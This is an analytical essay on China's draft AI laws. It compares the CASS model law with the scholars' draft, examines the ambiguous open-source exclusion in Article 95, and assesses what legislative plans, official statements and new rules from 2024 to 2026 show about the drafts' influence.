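*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who are based mainly in China, is the most detailed English comparison of the two proposals. It contrasts a centralised, precautionary CASS model law with a flexible scholars' draft that puts innovation first. It correctly identifies the main practical difference, that the scholars' draft does not require approval in advance.

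Some of the details are wrong or easy to misread. The summary of critical AI covers infrastructure, individual rights and "societal interests" but leaves out foundation models, the part that matters most for frontier risk. It also describes developers of critical AI as liable unless they can prove otherwise, but Article 85 puts that burden on providers. And it uses "general AI" to mean AI that is not critical, while CSET's footnote uses the same term for general-purpose AI. A reader of both could conclude that the most capable systems face the lighter liability rule.

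All five authors' names also appear in the list of creators of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the CASS text of June 2025. With all five names matching, they are almost certainly the same people. None of them helped to draft the scholars' proposal. Version 3.0 is later than the latest sources in their article, so they may have joined the CASS project after writing the comparison. Wang and colleagues did not favour the CASS text. They praised the scholars' draft for its legal innovations but recommended neither proposal as it stood, preferring to begin with judicial guidance and local trials and to develop a comprehensive law gradually.

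Zhu Yue, one of the five, was also first author of a Policy Forum article in *Science* in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), Zhu and his co-authors described a Chinese system with six pillars, including exemptions for open-source release and research, specialised internet courts, and the gradual introduction of products from closed tests to real-world use. They concluded that the system had encouraged open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. Their conclusion concerns Chinese regulation as a whole, and Xinhua's account mentions neither proposal, so it is not evidence of approval for the scholars' draft.

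Broad surveys of AI governance are even less reliable. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares frameworks in several jurisdictions, credits the scholars' draft with "urging stricter export controls on critical AI technologies". The draft has no such provision; the nearest is Article 79, which would let China retaliate against countries that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations in AI. The survey also lists both proposals among China's non-binding guidelines, alongside voluntary industry standards, although the proposals were meant for legislators, not for companies to follow.

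### What the open-source exclusion would cover

The analysts who mentioned the open-source exclusion did not determine its scope, which is least clear when a company gives a model away and also makes money from it.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of its foundation model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download for free. It also sells access to the same model over the internet. One user downloads the weights and builds a chatbot that defrauds pensioners. Another builds the same chatbot using the paid service. The company learns about both and does nothing.

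The download is the easier case because Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law. The company would have no duty to assess, register or align the released copy, though it could still be liable under other laws. The law would still cover the fraudster who sells the chatbot as a closed product, and he would be liable under Article 90.

Even here the company would first have to show that its model is open source, which the draft does not define. Article 19, which promotes open-source development, mentions source code, hardware designs and application services but not model weights. A company that published the weights but kept its training data and code secret might not qualify.

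It is harder to tell whether Article 95 excludes the paid service. Two of the article's three exclusions cover activities (personal or family use and scientific research), but the third covers a kind of AI. If the third exclusion applies to the model itself, the paid service is also excluded because it runs on the same model. If it applies to the way the company supplies the model, only the download is excluded.

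The second reading is more sensible. If "free" refers to price, the word would have little point when a company could charge for access and still keep the exclusion. However, "free and open-source" in English often means free to use and modify, which does not rule out charging. The second reading would also match the existing rules. Xinhua reported that under those rules a developer can release a model on a platform such as GitHub without filing it with regulators, but must file a model it offers as a service to the public.

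Suppose the law covers the paid service. Article 90 makes the provider of a foundation model jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that someone is building illegal products on the model and fails to act. But it makes an exception for "an open-source model", this time without the word "free". The company's model is open source, since anyone can download it. Read literally, Article 90 would excuse the company for failing to act against a paying customer who builds illegal products, even though it could have closed the customer's account.

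That result does not fit the reason for the exemption. Han Xuzhi's point that publishers cannot control later use is true of the download, but a company that sells access can stop serving a customer at any time.

The victims might also have a claim under Article 87, which makes the provider of an AI service jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that a user is infringing other people's rights and fails to act. Article 87 has no open-source exception. The victims would argue that the fraudster was a user of the service, and the company would reply that he was a developer building on its foundation model, so Article 90 applied. He fits both definitions in Article 94, and the draft has no rule for choosing between Articles 87 and 90. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by limiting the exception in Article 90 to copies that the provider does not host.

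The exclusion also weakens Concordia AI's case that the draft addresses frontier risks. Singer and Sheehan placed DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, at the global frontier and counted DeepSeek's models among China's high-quality open-source models. If such a model qualified as free and open-source AI, neither the critical AI duties nor the value alignment required by Article 77 would apply to the released copy, however capable it was.

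## What later Chinese legislation shows about those interpretations

By early December 2026, China had adopted several new sets of AI rules, but the government had not published a draft of a comprehensive AI law. Readers who took the scholars' draft in 2024 as a preview of an imminent statute were wrong about the timing. It is harder to judge whether they were wrong about the content, because some of the new rules resemble parts of the draft.

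### The work plans from 2024 to 2026

Like the State Council, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress publishes a yearly legislative plan. The two bodies have described AI legislation differently:

| Year | State Council | Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A draft Artificial Intelligence Law, in preparation | Projects on internet governance and the healthy development of AI |
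| 2025 | Legislative work on the healthy development of AI | Projects on unlawful online conduct and the healthy development of AI |
| 2026 | Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | Projects on cyberbullying and the healthy development of AI |

The State Council issued its 2024 legislative plan in May, two months after the scholars' draft came out. According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the plan listed the AI law among the bills in preparation for the second year running. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills for submission and 25 more in preparation, but no AI law. It has only a short sentence about advancing legislative work on AI's healthy development. The published text is abridged, but its annex repeats both lists, so the law was probably not left out by accident.

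So the named AI law did disappear in 2025, but only from the State Council's plan. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan, as revised that April, already used the phrase "healthy development" and named no AI law. Its 2025 and 2026 plans are almost identical on this point. All three plans put AI in the last of three groups, after bills already under review and bills due for a first reading. The committee asked "relevant parties" to speed up research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

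"Healthy development", a stock official phrase for growth kept within safe limits, was two years old by May 2026, so its appearance in that month's plans did not mark a change of policy. The new word in those plans was "comprehensive". The State Council's 2025 wording could have meant a few regulations or amendments to other laws, but the 2026 wording, which Legal Daily quoted, again suggests a general law on AI.

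But the State Council also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and major uses of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises the plan the same way. The State Council apparently wants a general law and separate rules at the same time, which does not settle the scholars' dispute over timing.

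A place on the preparatory list does not explain the delay. On the State Council's 2023 list, a healthcare security bill stood two places after the AI law, and by 2026 the Standing Committee was reviewing it. Cyberbullying is an even closer comparison, because it appears in the same phrase as AI in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft cyberbullying law on 29 July, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). That project had narrowed from "internet governance" in 2024 to one specific problem in 2026, while the AI project had not become any more specific.

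### What officials said in 2026

Officials talked about AI legislation throughout the year, usually as a subject for research. In its work report on 9 March, the Standing Committee promised to strengthen legislative research on AI. Xu Anbiao, a committee member, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and that China had to balance regulating the technology with protecting it.

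Three days later Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research on AI legislation. In the same remarks, reported in Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), the minister said that China would introduce regulations on airspace management that year, but set no deadline for AI legislation. Vice-minister Wu Zeng made a similar distinction in May, according to the Global Times website. Wu said the government would "formulate" regulations on the national unified market, but would "accelerate research on and advance" comprehensive AI legislation.

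The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, seemed to go further on 31 July. TMTPost, citing the newspaper Securities Times, reported that NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi had promised to speed up the "AI law", a name that had been missing from the State Council's plan since 2025. IT Home used the name in its headline but not in its account of Jiang's remarks. Reporters may have supplied the name themselves, so this is weak evidence that the government had returned to a named bill.

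On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation on AI. Caixin reported that this legislation was to provide the main framework of China's AI law, alongside rules for data, computing power, algorithms and major applications. "Basic" suggests a statute of principles, which would be closer to the general provisions Zhang Linghan called for in 2024 than to the 96 articles her group wrote. Caixin's report gives no date or drafter for the legislation and notes that China still had no national AI statute.

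The most recent official step came on 26 November, when the National Data Administration asked for public comment on draft guidelines with 12 measures for AI, Xinhua reported. The guidelines would apply China's system of data property rights to AI training, clarify who is liable when data changes hands, and "support and encourage" paying for data. Article 24 of the scholars' draft would let developers train on copyrighted data without paying. The two provisions are compatible, because the guidelines would encourage payment rather than require it, and data property rights are different from copyright. But officials would have little reason to promote payment if they expected free training data to become the norm.

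### An official's forecast from July 2024

Four months after the scholars' draft came out, Wang Hongyu gave a more accurate picture of what would follow. Wang directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which works on bills for the legislature. He described a phased approach in a speech in Beijing on 11 July 2024, which Geopolitechs summarised. Lawmakers would first extend existing laws through interpretation, for instance on the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would legislate for particular uses of AI. Small, quickly passed laws or amendments to existing ones would address urgent problems. He said general AI legislation should deal with the issues common to the whole field.

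Wang Hongyu also warned against exaggerating the risks. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, as a law that held back an industry. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. That forecast has held up so far, as has Sheehan's similar estimate. The law firm Akin Gump reported that the State Council planned to submit a draft in 2024, but it did not do so.

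Much of what happened over the next two years fits the speech, which was a better guide to that period than the scholars' 96-article draft. Provinces and cities began drafting their own AI regulations. Rules on AI companions were first drafted in December 2025 and finalized in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Lawmakers added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law instead of waiting for a separate statute.

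### Why the labelling rules do not prove influence

Article 48 of the scholars' draft deals with labels on AI-generated content. In March 2025, a year after the draft came out, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued rules on the same subject, which took effect in September. The rules require providers to add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's data. The shared subject and the timing are not enough to show that the government took up the scholars' proposal.

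But China already had labelling duties. The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, required providers to mark the content their systems generated, and to label it conspicuously if it might mislead the public. In August 2023, the rules on generative AI repeated the requirement, and China's cybersecurity standards committee published a guide that distinguished visible from hidden marks. Regulators therefore had the basis for the 2025 rules before Zhang's group published its draft. The drafters and the regulators most likely both built on the 2023 rules.

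Stronger evidence of influence would be a feature that appeared first in the scholars' draft and then in an official rule, or an official's statement about where an idea came from. The evidence is closer to that standard for the scholars' suggestions on the 2023 generative AI rules, because the official draft can be compared with the final text.

Zhang herself may well have had some influence. Geopolitechs described her as an active contributor to consultations on AI regulation when it recommended her analysis of the labelling rules. But she could have given officials the same advice without writing a model law, so evidence of her influence would not show that the draft had any.

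The same caution applies to shared language. Wang Hongyu told his audience that not developing was the greatest insecurity, a slogan Zhang had used for the Beihang symposium. But Zhang had taken it from a report on Premier Li Qiang, so Wang may not have got it from Zhang.

### Ethics reviews and the Cybersecurity Law

The scholars' draft makes ethics review part of the risk assessment that Article 42 requires before a product launch. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics. As AI Safety in China describes them, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. These institutions may send the reviews to an outside service centre, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier version required committees only "where conditions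 permit", but the ministry dropped that qualification.

This idea is also older than the scholars' draft. General rules on ethics reviews in science and technology, in force since December 2023, already covered AI. They required institutions doing sensitive research to have ethics committees, and they required a second expert review for certain projects, including some highly autonomous decision systems. The 2026 measures adapted that system to AI and added the service centres.

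CAICT, the ministry's research institute, employs the drafter Cheng Ying. It plans to help write the supporting standards and may open its own review centre. Cheng complained in 2024 that companies faced overlapping security assessments and ethics reviews. The new measures still keep ethics review as a separate procedure, so if Cheng was pressing for a single process, that effort failed.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, resembles the scholars' safety duties least. Its new AI clause commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no specific duty on any company. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the amendments gave "solid" legal grounds for trustworthy and controllable AI, which seems overstated because a developer cannot breach the clause.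 The clause is closer to the draft's chapter on supporting industry than to its rules on critical AI.

The revision of the Cybersecurity Law began before the scholars' draft, with changes the Cyberspace Administration proposed in 2022, though these covered other subjects. Companies also had safety duties before the draft, since the 2023 generative AI rules required a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion.

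A fairer test of the draft's influence is whether later rules adopted its more distinctive proposals: the critical AI class, with registration and yearly assessments for large foundation models, and the value alignment duty in Article 77. None of the three sets of rules reproduces that scheme. In July 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in a DigiChina forum that China still emphasised the safety of applications and imposed only "modest requirements" on foundation models. Concordia AI had read the scholars' proposals as a sign that the government might consider safety measures for the most capable systems. Officials may be considering such measures, but the scholars' versions have not become national rules.

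### Open-weight models

Article 95 would exclude free and open-source AI from the law, however capable it is. Official support for open-source AI was still strong in 2026. The State Council encouraged an open-source ecosystem in its "AI+" policy of 2025, and Xi Jinping repeated the commitment at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Two weeks later, according to IT Home, Jiang Yi celebrated more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models, as well as Chinese open-source models with around a trillion parameters.

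This support is weak evidence that the draft predicted policy. Companies could already publish a model's weights without filing the model under the 2023 rules, so Article 95 would have turned an existing practice into law.

Since then the debate has moved towards treating open models differently according to their capabilities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a roundtable convened by a Supreme People's Court tribunal. Under it, developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

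Cheung and Wang also name Zhang among the experts who have argued for tiered regulation of open models. If they are right, Zhang, who led the drafting group, now favours a finer distinction than the one in the draft's Article 95.

As of August, none of this was law. But the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials had raised the leakage and theft of AI technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the DigiChina forum that it was unclear whether talk of restrictions came from concern about AI alignment or about losing know-how, but the ministry's meetings suggest the latter.

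If Chen's scheme became law, a Chinese company would have to pass a security assessment before publishing the weights of a frontier model. It would also have to meet export controls if the authorities treated worldwide publication as an export.

Article 95 excludes open-source AI only from the AI law itself, so it would not remove either requirement if a separate law imposed it. Han Xuzhi argues that publishers cannot control a released model, but that would not count against checks before release, when the company still has the only copy.
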